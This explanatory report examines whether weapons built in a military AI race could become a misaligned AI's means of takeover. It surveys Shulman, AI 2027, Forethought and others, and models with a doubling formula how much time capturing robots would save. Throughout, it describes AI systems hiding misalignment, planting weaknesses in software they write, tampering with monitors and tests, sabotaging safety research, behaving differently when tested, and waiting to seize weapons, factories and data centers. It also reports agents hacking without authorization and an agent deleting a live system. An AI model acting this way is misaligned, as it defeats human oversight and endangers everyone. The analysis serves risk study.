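# Whether Weapons Built in a Military AI Race Could Become a Misaligned AI's Means of Force

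## What it would mean for an AI to take over an arsenal

Armed forces are buying weapons that software can steer and aim, and linking them to networks through which software can also give the orders. Some researchers worry that an AI system with goals of its own could take control of weapons a state built for use against a rival, and that neither state would then control them.

The military AI buildup behind this worry is recent. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) date the turning point to 2017, when the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to speed its use of machine learning and China published a national AI plan covering both security and the economy. They cite an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled between 2022 and 2023, to $9.2 billion. The Pentagon is now creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant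 to unify the military's scattered drone programs. A November 30 memo calls for it to begin operating on October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Rivalry drives much of this buildup. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how each country feels it must rapidly match the others' new capabilities. Smaller wars add to the pressure by letting states test AI-enabled weapons and show rivals what the weapons can do, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out.

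The race to build the most capable general-purpose AI is separate from the military AI race, and the same states are not necessarily in both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little sign that China is yet racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The danger to arsenals arises when the first race produces an AI able to run a campaign of its own and the second produces a stock of weapons that takes orders from software.

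### Misaligned AI and takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research by an international group of experts, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may train a system toward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems trained on people's ratings of their answers became more persuasive to the raters without getting more answers right. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. In another experiment, an AI agent was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

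The main reason to expect a capable misaligned AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues explain that an AI with more resources and a better chance of survival is more likely to succeed at whatever it is trying to do, so it could seek power without being conscious or hostile toward people. They add that the most powerful systems will probably be ones that states commission to extend their own influence.

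Experts disagree about how likely such an AI is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also discuss the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence in advance, and they read this as his reason for discounting the threat. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), misaligned AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. These attempts fall far short of a bid for power over a society, but they do show that agents will take actions nobody authorized.

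Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains power over human society that people can no longer reverse. It is the most extreme form of what researchers call loss of control. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, note that this term covers everything from a chatbot that bypasses a guardrail to a system that resists shutdown and gathers resources worldwide. An AI that misdirected one squadron for an afternoon would be a loss of control, perhaps a lethal one, but not a takeover.

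Misalignment alone would not give an AI control of an arsenal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes alignment from control. In its account, a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but sufficient safety measures might also keep an unaligned system under control. It is still disputed whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable system.

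### What there is to capture

Weapons fleets are the most obvious part of an arsenal for an AI to take over. The Pentagon, for example, is buying low-cost attack drones through its Drone Dominance Program, which aims for more than 200,000 by January 2028, according to Owen West's written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Some fleets will consist of autonomous weapons, which the US military defines as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that this definition depends on the human operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication, and that international forums have not agreed on a definition.

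Few weapons clearly meet the test today. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator involved, even without radio control. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande take a stricter view in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They hold that no one has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job by itself, though they say the V2U comes closest. However, a fleet need not be autonomous to be at risk, because anyone who controls the link to a remotely piloted drone can give it orders.

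A command system is the people, software and communications through which a military sees events and gives orders. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is the leading American example. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal program and, in effect, the central part of its plan to connect the services. Bondar and Mande argue that such software should count as a weapon once it can pick targets and assign drones to them, because the software then makes the decision to kill. They add that Maven is far from that point, since its designers built it for intelligence and targeting, and it does not plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time. Ukraine's Delta, which integrates the country's roughly 400 types of drone, comes closer. An AI that captured Maven today would gain a picture of the battlefield and a strong influence over what commanders believe, but not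 control of the whole force.

Munitions and the plants that make them matter because fighting uses up weapons. At the Scranton Army Ammunition Plant in Pennsylvania, workers and machines forge the steel bodies of artillery shells. Protected sites matter because an AI needs computers to run on and may want them somewhere that is hard to enter, switch off or bomb. The National Security Agency's Utah Data Center, on a military base, is one such site.

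### Three ways of gaining control

Capturing a weapon, a factory or a site means gaining effective control of something that others built, which is different from having authority over it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes the hurried alert of American Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Because only one launch center was running and the missiles had no coded locks, a single crew could physically have launched them, though it had no right to. Likewise, whether an AI has captured a weapon depends on what it could make the weapon do, whatever its formal permissions are.

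The most familiar route is intrusion, or breaking into a system without permission. Militaries have long prepared for it. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that unauthorized parties could cause by interfering.

Installed access is control an AI has because people put it inside the system. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a Ministry of Defence that deploys an AI to manage military supplies and gives it access to inventories, procurement, transport and budgets. Over six months, the AI reroutes supplies according to its own threat assessments and justifies its decisions well enough to satisfy its overseers. The ministry finds out during a war, when forward positions run short of supplies. The AI never has to break in, and rules against unauthorized interference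 do not cover it because the ministry authorized its access.

Bollinger and colleagues argue that this route needs no ability that AI lacks today. They cite a modest real incident from December 2025, when an AI coding agent at Amazon Web Services, working on a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Neither the imagined AI nor the real one was seeking power, so the cases are evidence of what an AI can do with legitimate access, but little evidence about motive. People largely decide how far that access extends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of a deployment that affect the risk: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. A military that gives an AI a working role in a command system raises all three.

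The remaining way an AI could take over a weapon is by having written its software or designed the system. The AI would not need to break in here either, because it could have built the means of control into the finished product. American officials already have the same worry about foreign manufacturers. In a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a speaker explained that US units need cheap drones but cannot buy them from Chinese companies, which hold more than 90 percent of the world market for small non-military drones, for fear of weaknesses in the software or the supply chain.

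AI now helps write Pentagon software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction, in force since September 8, that encourages this use but classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety, and development teams must record which models they used. These rules are real obstacles, but they rely on reviewers who look mostly for mistakes, and a capable AI that meant to hide something would write it to pass that kind of review.

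An AI could also help build another AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* discusses companies that hand AI research over to AI agents. Misaligned agents could produce misaligned successors and sabotage the tests meant to catch them. If a military then adopted such a successor for its command system, it would be giving a misaligned AI access to that system, even though every person involved had acted in good faith.

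### Four conditions, and a warehouse of drones

Captured weapons would give an AI power only if they obeyed it, stayed out of their owners' control, kept working, and could reach targets that matter. These four conditions are this report's own framework and do not come from the literature.

Suppose an army keeps a thousand small attack drones on charging racks in a warehouse. The drones receive new software and, in wartime, missions over a network. A misaligned AI gains control of the server that runs the network.

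Whether an AI could use the drones depends on how much of the work people still do. CSIS estimates that a single strike by a first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who approves the attack. A thousand simultaneous strikes would therefore take 3,000 to 6,000 people. Software could replace the pilots, who already work over a radio link, but it could not fit a warhead or carry a drone outside. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also counts soldiers' ability to refuse unethical orders among the natural brakes on war. Most of these obstacles disappear if the army stores its drones armed, in containers that open on command.

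The owners still physically control the site, so officers who notice a mission that nobody ordered can cut the power, unplug the network or lock the doors. After launch they can jam the radio links, which makes most current drones crash or drift off course. A more autonomous drone that finds its own way and its own target would fly on through jamming, so its owners could not recall it, but the AI could not redirect it either.

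Even if the AI controlled every drone in a stockpile, it would soon run out, because an attack drone of this type can fly only once. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. At 200,000 a month, 1,000 drones would last less than four hours. To keep fighting, the AI would need more drones, charged batteries, and people or robots to handle them.

Small battery-powered drones fly a few tens of kilometers at most, so what an AI could attack with them depends on where they are stored. A thousand of them might matter a great deal near a capital, or near the data center where engineers could shut the AI down, but at a desert depot they would threaten only the depot.

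Which condition is harder to meet also depends on how the AI gained control. An AI that broke in has to make the drones accept its commands, then hide or hold its position against defenders who are looking for it. An AI that the army installed to manage the warehouse can command the drones from the start, but the army knows which system it is and how to shut it off. An AI that wrote the drones' software may already have met both conditions, provided that its code passed review and that it foresaw, months or years earlier, the situation in which it would want to use the drones.

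A real arsenal holds many such warehouses, alongside ships, aircraft, missiles and factories, and there are three views of how the conditions apply at that scale. The first is that states in a military AI race are building the means of takeover themselves, so a misaligned AI would only have to gain control of what already exists. The second is that captured weapons would matter little, because an AI capable of seizing an arsenal could build better means of its own or get its way without weapons. The third is that human crews, separated networks and rival forces would defeat an attempted seizure, so strong armed forces are a protection.

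## The case that a military buildup would supply the means of takeover

At its strongest, the first of these views runs as follows:

1. Rivalry pushes states to automate their armed forces, and the factories behind them, faster than they can check the AIs involved.
2. Some of the AIs that design or run these forces may be misaligned without anyone knowing it.
3. Such an AI gains by waiting, since each month of buildup adds to what it could command and leaves fewer people in a position to stop it.
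4. When the AI finally acts, the force that decides the outcome is therefore one that people built and paid for.

The argument relies mostly on the AI having been given access to the weapons, or having designed them, and much less on it hacking into them. This makes two of the four conditions easier to meet, since the weapons already take orders from the AI and people keep them working until robots can do so.

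### Shulman's waiting branch

The researcher Carl Shulman described this kind of takeover in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. His account starts with computers. Every tool people have for shaping or watching an AI is software, including the training process, the instruments that examine the AI's internal workings and any lie detector researchers may one day build. An AI that took over the servers it ran on, or planted weaknesses in systems it was helping to design, could tamper with all of these tools, and its makers would keep getting good reports. Shulman thinks people could lose at this point, perhaps long before any violence, because they could no longer stop the AI from preparing.

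Such an AI might move early, using means that need little hardware. If it waits, people go on building chip factories, computers and robots, and eventually a stock of military hardware far larger than anything they control directly. The takeover could then be very short. A government gives an order to its largely automated military, the military does not obey, and the people who remain have nothing that could defeat it. Shulman adds that the force might be only months old, because robotic industry could grow quickly.

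The AI could do all of this without escaping from its developer's computers. Large data centers are few and easy to find, so an AI that needs a lot of computing power would have trouble hiding elsewhere. If it stays where it is and seems helpful, people will keep supplying it with electricity, chips and factories.

Shulman argues that distrust between countries could lead governments to allow a robot army that might overthrow them. A country that is a year or two ahead in AI can put off building such an army. Once its rivals catch up, each side fears being helpless against an opponent that builds first, and to avoid that, leaders may accept a risk to everyone. Even a country that built no robot soldiers would probably have robotic factories, and AIs would run those too.

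Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give a single AI control of every robot. Shulman replied that dividing up control would not help if AIs had designed all the systems to be vulnerable. His reply depends on a strong assumption, which he states openly, that every AI in this scenario is already working against people, including the ones meant to check the others. The waiting branch therefore describes what could happen after oversight has failed everywhere, but gives much less reason to expect that failure.

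Tom Davidson, who studies coups at the research group Forethought, sees a practical obstacle here. In a 2025 interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he discussed an AI company that tries to build secret control into a country's weapons. A real military would have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment. Contractors would review the designs, using human engineers or weaker AIs, and the military would already be on guard against Chinese infiltration. Davidson said that he did not know whether one AI could build secret control into all of this equipment, and that it might be really hard. An AI that wanted control for itself would face the same difficulty.

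### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea as a dated story in *AI 2027*, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but they stress that the story is one possible future among many. It has two endings, and the military buildup occurs mainly in the one where the race continues.

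A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival, DeepCent, by a few months. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 is misaligned and secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By early 2028, Agent-5 is advising much of the American government.

The buildup starts when Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using DeepCent's AI to develop new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and the ability to launch a nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises weapons that can resist all of these within a few months. The generals are uneasy about taking people out of the decision loop, but they go ahead. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States.

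To build faster, both countries open special economic zones, where the government waives most regulations and an AI plans production. Human workers build the factories, following instructions that the AI sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones produce some weapons and some consumer goods, but mostly more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

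In 2029, with both sides heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace deal. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The replacement takes place under international monitoring. But the American and Chinese AIs had already agreed in 2028 to support each other against people, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. Through the deal, the AIs avoid a war with each other, and a single AI ends up in charge of both countries' machines.

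Consensus-1 then waits longer than a human plotter would, because waiting makes success more certain. More zones open around the world, and most people conclude that the AI is safe. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

The arsenal thus does very little of the killing. It contributes mainly at an earlier stage, when fear of the other side's weapons persuades officials to hand over the zones and remove human checks. Later, hardly anyone would think of starting a fight, because everyone knows that people would lose. The robots can also keep factories and power plants running once the human workers are dead. But only deterring human resistance requires weapons. The AI could get the rest from an intense rivalry and a large supply of general-purpose robots.

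The timing also weakens the arsenal's role in *AI 2027*, where the buildup mostly makes a risky takeover safe for Agent-5. The zones open after December 2027, which was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control of their future, according to the scenario. Agent-5 might already have been able to stage a coup that month, but it held back because people could probably still have switched it off.

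### Why an AI would want an army at all

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2019), Turchin and Denkenberger questioned an assumption common in early writing on superintelligence, that the first such AI would be so far ahead of everyone else that it could win without anything resembling a war. They argue that an AI whose goals cover the whole planet, or have no time limit, will come into conflict with others who could stop it: its owners, states, rival developers and other AIs. It will therefore want the means to defeat them.

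Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even a benevolent AI would need to be able to beat its rivals in order to protect everyone. They compare it to the Soviet Union, which set out to improve workers' lives but spent a large part of its resources on the Cold War. An AI with modest goals would not need this ability, but they expect such an AI to have little influence on events.

Their argument supports less than it may seem to, because their definition of militarization covers any instrument that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation, including hacking and propaganda as well as missiles. An AI could have a strong drive to militarize and still have no use for a captured tank. They think the choice of weapons depends on how quickly the AI improves. One that improves slowly will face rivals of similar strength and will need more destructive hardware, while one that is far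 ahead could rely on small, precise means.

They also report that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks an AI would probably not build its own military infrastructure, because people would notice. He thinks it would be more likely to seize existing nuclear weapons or make very small weapons. An arms race would partly solve this problem for the AI, because people expect an army in an arms race to order more weapons.

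Turchin and Denkenberger make a stronger argument about why an AI would benefit from waiting to rebel. An AI that rebels early has to escape and improve itself at the same time, and each task interferes with the other. Escaping favors a small, agile program that attends to its surroundings, whereas self-improvement takes a larger program that attends to its own workings for long periods. Rebellion also turns the AI's owners into enemies. An AI that cooperates with its owners avoids these problems and should outpace one that rebels. Military owners would probably be the most willing to help an AI gain power over the outside world, and the AI could still turn on them after they had won together.

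Armies are adopting AI for their own reasons, using it in planning, logistics and targeting. Turchin and Denkenberger trace the idea of armies turning to AI to a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem, in which a character predicts that the nuclear arms race will lead both superpowers to automate their headquarters. The character expects parliaments to then lose their say, because a debate over funding would give the other side time to get ahead.

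Rendall and colleagues discuss this danger as part of a wider argument against racing to build superintelligence. They describe three risks: a rival may win, the race may start a war, or people may lose control to the AI itself. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The first state to get superintelligence might be able to dominate all others, but an AI that escaped its makers' control could become dominant instead. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it tempts each side to cut corners on safety, and it also speeds up the automation of warfare.

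However, Rendall and colleagues do not argue that a superintelligence would need an army. The methods they describe include copying itself across the internet, persuading people to leave it running, hacking critical systems and offering its services to foreign governments. Their work gives good support to the claim that rivalry makes states careless, but little to the claim that captured weapons would decide the outcome.

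### When people use AI to seize power

These works all concern an AI that acts for itself, although the AI that Turchin and Denkenberger describe may work with its owners for a long time first. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals mainly with people who use AI, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company, but some of its reasoning also applies to an AI acting for itself.

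One route to a coup that Forethought describes is hacking the robots and autonomous weapons that a state's military has already deployed. Militaries are vulnerable to cyberattack today, but Forethought judges that their weapons are not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to produce a coup. Automation would change this, especially if a single developer's AIs designed most of the new systems in a hurry and reused the same software. A few weaknesses might then expose most of the force to hacking. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious, but thinks a state facing a serious threat might see a poorly tested weapon as the lesser evil.

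The attacker would not need to control the whole force. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. An army could therefore become dangerous well before it was fully automated.

Davidson told Filan that a small number of troops can be enough for a coup, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. The book argues that soldiers do not want to fight each other and mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters so try to convince everyone that the outcome is already settled, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with 10 percent of a country's military AIs, as long as the other 90 percent are designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

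This reasoning applies only partly to an AI acting for itself. Machines that stand still in a crisis would do so whoever was behind the coup. Human soldiers might accept a general as their new president, but they probably wouldn't accept an AI unless it found a person to act as its front. A coup would also win only one country, and foreign armies would have strong reason to fight an AI that had just overthrown a government.

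Forethought describes one way a human coup could lead to an AI takeover. If people staged a coup with the help of an AI, not knowing that it was misaligned and hiding its goals, the AI might later seize power from them. It would then take control of an army that had already defeated its human opponents.

### Whether misalignment could stay hidden

The weakest premise in the argument is that nobody discovers the misalignment, or at least nobody acts on it, while states spend years building. The longer the buildup takes, the less likely this is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-five chance each year that someone finds out. The AI would then stay hidden for three years about half the time, but for ten years only about 11 percent of the time. This helps explain why the best-known versions of the argument involve a very fast buildup. Shulman speaks of months, and in *AI 2027*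 less than three years pass between the creation of Agent-4 and the end. Real military programs have been slower.

A misaligned AI might also have good reasons not to wait. Shulman mentions that its developer could replace it with a newer model that has other goals, and that someone could discover it while it waited. If several AIs had different goals, the least patient one might act first and alert everyone to the danger. Rendall and colleagues add that people and an AI could come to fear each other's next move, which would give both an incentive to strike first even if both would have preferred to cooperate.

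The AIs seen behaving in misaligned ways so far have not bided their time. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of incidents in 2026 as evidence that AIs already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The AIs' impatience is only mildly reassuring, since an AI that was successfully waiting to act would not appear in a list of incidents.

Davidson thinks an AI would find it hard to hide its goals without help. He expects developers to be able to give an AI a secret loyalty to a person before any AI can conceal goals of its own. A developer could put a huge research effort into training the AI to pass every test, while a scheming AI would have to work out for itself what the tests were and when it was safe to act. The AIs in *AI 2027* think in a form that people cannot read. *AI 2027* concedes that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest, readable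 English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the whole story would be more hopeful.

Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced AIs can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior because of it. A military could therefore test an AI for months and learn only how it behaves during tests. Experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it gained control.

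Proponents' best reply is that the AI does not need perfect secrecy. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gets caught. An older model that monitors it finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks a lot about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining makes the warning signs disappear without fixing the problem.

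This reply rescues the argument, but it changes the premise from nobody knowing to people having serious evidence and carrying on regardless. That is a prediction about politics, and it could easily be wrong. Agent-4 would have been shelved if two members of that committee had voted the other way, and the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* starts from the same decision. Commanders might also be harder to reassure than a company's managers, because a weapon that may not obey orders is of little use against a rival.

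How leaders would respond to evidence of misalignment probably depends on how close the race is, but the two main accounts disagree about how. Shulman thinks that a country with a lead of a year or two can hold back, and that the danger comes when rivals draw level. In *AI 2027*, the American lead grows to three months, and China, frightened by the evidence, offers large concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning.

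## The case that captured weapons would matter little

An AI that plans to seize the weapons states are building has to stay hidden until they are built. A more capable or more hurried AI might act without them. Seizing thousands of guarded weapons would take rare and powerful skills, and some researchers think an AI with those skills would gain more by using them elsewhere.

### Means that depend on knowledge

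In the interview with Patel where he set out the waiting branch, Shulman also described an early branch, in which the AI has an enormous capacity for thought but almost no hardware. He expects such an AI to favor methods that need a lot of knowledge but few physical goods, and his main examples are cyber attack and engineered disease. He compares this preference to AI research, where better software immediately makes every existing chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only after a factory has made new chips.

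An AI could steal money through cyber attacks, as North Korea already does. Shulman does not think it could build a national army with tens of billions of stolen dollars, but it could pay people to carry out tasks under false pretenses. Engineered disease would serve partly as a threat. An AI able to kill most of humanity would have roughly the bargaining position of a nuclear power, and governments might hesitate to destroy the data centers it runs on.

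Shulman concedes that this threat would not be enough for a takeover. It would hold governments off while the AI built robots and factories that could keep running without people. The AI could therefore use its knowledge instead of a captured arsenal to protect itself, but it would still need a large stock of machines.

Human allies might provide some of the fighters and weapons an AI would need. Shulman cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local groups with grievances against the empire supplied most of the fighters and later lost their own independence. An AI could offer technology to countries behind in the AI race and make their existing weapons more effective by finding targets and aiming better. Shulman puts the ratio of losses in the initial invasions of the two Iraq wars at about 100 to 1, and credits much of it to smarter American weapons. An AI with such allies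 would benefit from their weapons without having to capture them.

### Numbers and intelligence

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, the writer Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with only human-level abilities could defeat humanity through their numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

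Karnofsky's estimate assumes human-level AI arrives around 2036. He notes that a later date would raise the number of copies, so an earlier one should lower it. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each work at 60 times human speed, equivalent to 18 million people. That is far fewer than in Karnofsky's estimate, but still several times the size of the US armed forces.

Karnofsky's argument does not depend on AIs capturing weapons. He allows that they might, which would make their task easier. The AIs in his scenario need an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They might rent one through human allies, or hide one inside a company's data center while appearing to do their normal work. He adds that if AIs already operated many drones and other weapons, they could use those to defend a piece of territory.

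Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, rely more on superior intelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their chapter on a conflict with such an AI is titled "We'd Lose". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* warns against counting on people to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs, and discusses technologies that an advanced AI might develop. If they are right, existing arsenals hardly matter, because the AI could win with tools that nobody has built yet.

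This prediction is hard to test. Patel, who had interviewed Yudkowsky earlier, suggested that Yudkowsky would compare the situation to chess, where a strong program will beat you but you cannot say how, because if you could, you would play as well as the program. Shulman replied that people can still describe the kinds of moves available, and that if a takeover is likely, sketching a plausible one should not be very hard. The Argument's critical review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone and considers this the book's strongest argument, but finds that the book leaves other premises undefended.

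A participant in a discussion at the newsletter Understanding AI makes a more practical objection. If Europeans had reached the Americas without modern tools or weapons, they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. An AI today could instead order parts from existing factories and hire people to assemble them, but it would depend on those people, and any of them might become suspicious.

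### Cyber agents that need no fleet

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that researchers worry too much about physical weapons. A drone or tank that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition or breaks down, so they think a single rogue weapon is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Military cyber agents, AIs that plan and carry out cyber operations by themselves, would not have these limits. An agent could copy itself across many networks, and defenders would have to find every copy. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services gives them leverage over rivals.

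Dubber and Lazar do not think this requires superintelligence. In 2025 they judged that AI tools could already handle most stages of an operation but were weakest at reliably directing the whole operation. AI agents' attempts to hack outside companies in 2026 suggest that this weakness is shrinking. Dubber and Lazar also consider the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to work without supervision. They answer that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than the physical world, and that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt.

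The worms are good evidence that software can do great damage without a fleet of weapons, but they did not give anyone lasting control over a society. An AI that shut down electricity and water would also threaten the supplies its own computers need. Dubber and Lazar compare a cyber agent with a single rogue weapon, but an AI might capture a whole fleet along with its stores of fuel and ammunition.

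Their argument also gives some support to the idea that a military race would supply the means of takeover. The cyber agent is itself a weapon, and they expect rivalry to push states into using it before fully testing it. A state could therefore build what a misaligned AI needs even if the AI never took control of a drone.

### How much time capture would save

An AI that needs machines can capture them or build its own. The better option depends on how long each takes, how likely people are to notice, how much the AI needs people's help, and how reliable the machines are.

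The time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an AI has *s* robots and uses them to make more, so that its stock doubles every *T*. After a time *t*, it has *s* × 2^(*t*/*T*) robots. It matches an existing stock of *S* robots when

*t* = *T* × log₂(*S*/*s*).

Capturing the existing stock of robots would save the AI the time it would need to build that many itself. If it has 10,000 robots and could capture 5 million, its own stock would have to double about nine times to match. Capture would save about nine years if the AI's stock doubles every year, but only about nine months if it doubles every month.

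The size of the arsenal has a limited effect, since capturing 10 million robots instead of 5 million would save the AI only one more doubling. The saving also depends on how many robots the AI already has. An AI with a million robots would save just over two doublings by capturing 5 million. But capture matters most when physical growth is slow, because each doubling then takes longer.

The formula treats captured machines as equal to the ones an AI could build, which overstates the value of capture. Most weapons cannot make more weapons, so a captured fleet would not grow, while the AI's own stock would keep doubling. If that stock started at 10,000 robots and doubled every month, it would match a fleet of 5 million after nine months and be eight times as large three months later. For this reason, captured factories would be more useful than captured weapons. However, the formula also assumes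 that the AI already has the first 10,000 robots and everything they need to reproduce, and getting that far might take longer than several of the later doublings.

### How fast robots could multiply

Nobody has built an economy in which robots make more robots without human labor, so every estimate of how fast one would double relies on comparisons or models. *AI 2027* offers several comparisons. The human economy doubles about every 20 years, and fast-growing countries have sometimes doubled theirs in less than ten. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, which suggests that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself about as quickly. Plants and insects can double in weeks. In the scenario, the special economic zones double in about a year, or less because they can trade with the rest of the economy.

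In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give two examples of how fast automated industry could grow. If automated factories take two years to copy themselves and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, their number doubles about every two and a half years. In the second example, a robot that costs $100,000 and works almost around the clock might do $250,000 worth of work a year. Even after running costs, it would earn enough to buy a second robot in less than six months. They also mention that fruit flies can double their combined weight in less than a week, though they do not predict that industry will grow that fast.

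Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026). He uses official tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others to calculate how quickly their factories and equipment could reproduce themselves if robots and computers did all the work. With present-day technology, this would take about a year if all output were reinvested, or about two years if people consumed some of it. These figures are for an economy that concentrates on mining, metals and machinery, and Binder finds that the United States would need several years to shift to that mix of industries.

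The table applies the formula to these estimates, for an AI that has 10,000 robots and could capture 5 million.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time saved by capture |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that copy themselves (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 2.5 years | 22 years |
| Automated economy with some consumption (Binder) | 2 years | 18 years |
| Automated economy with full reinvestment (Binder) | 1 year | 9 years |
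| Robots that pay for more robots (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| Growth as fast as fruit flies (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 1 week | 9 weeks |

Some critics think such estimates understate how fast industry could grow. Binder himself argues in *The AI industrial explosion part 3* that manufacturers chose today's methods when labor was expensive and workers had to be present. Industry could grow faster with methods designed for nearly free labor. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) treats the doubling times of living things as an upper limit on the speed of growth, but a reader objects that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design.

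Other critics expect slower growth. One reader of Binder's work suspects that chip production would become a bottleneck, perhaps after the first few doublings, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but says he has not studied the problem in detail. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analysis shows rapid growth is possible but does little to establish how likely it is.

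Robot production today is much slower than most of these estimates. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI. Output was doubling every six months, but they distrust this trend because it started from almost nothing. Output of robotic arms, a much more mature product, doubles about every eight years.

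Denain and Rivière also looked at how wars and other shocks have sped up production. They think a surge in demand could cut the doubling times for mature types of robot to 10–16 months. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build, and the current world supply of precision gearboxes would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could plausibly be making 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. These figures mostly leave out robots building robots and assume ordinary human managers run the factories, so they do not refute the faster estimates.

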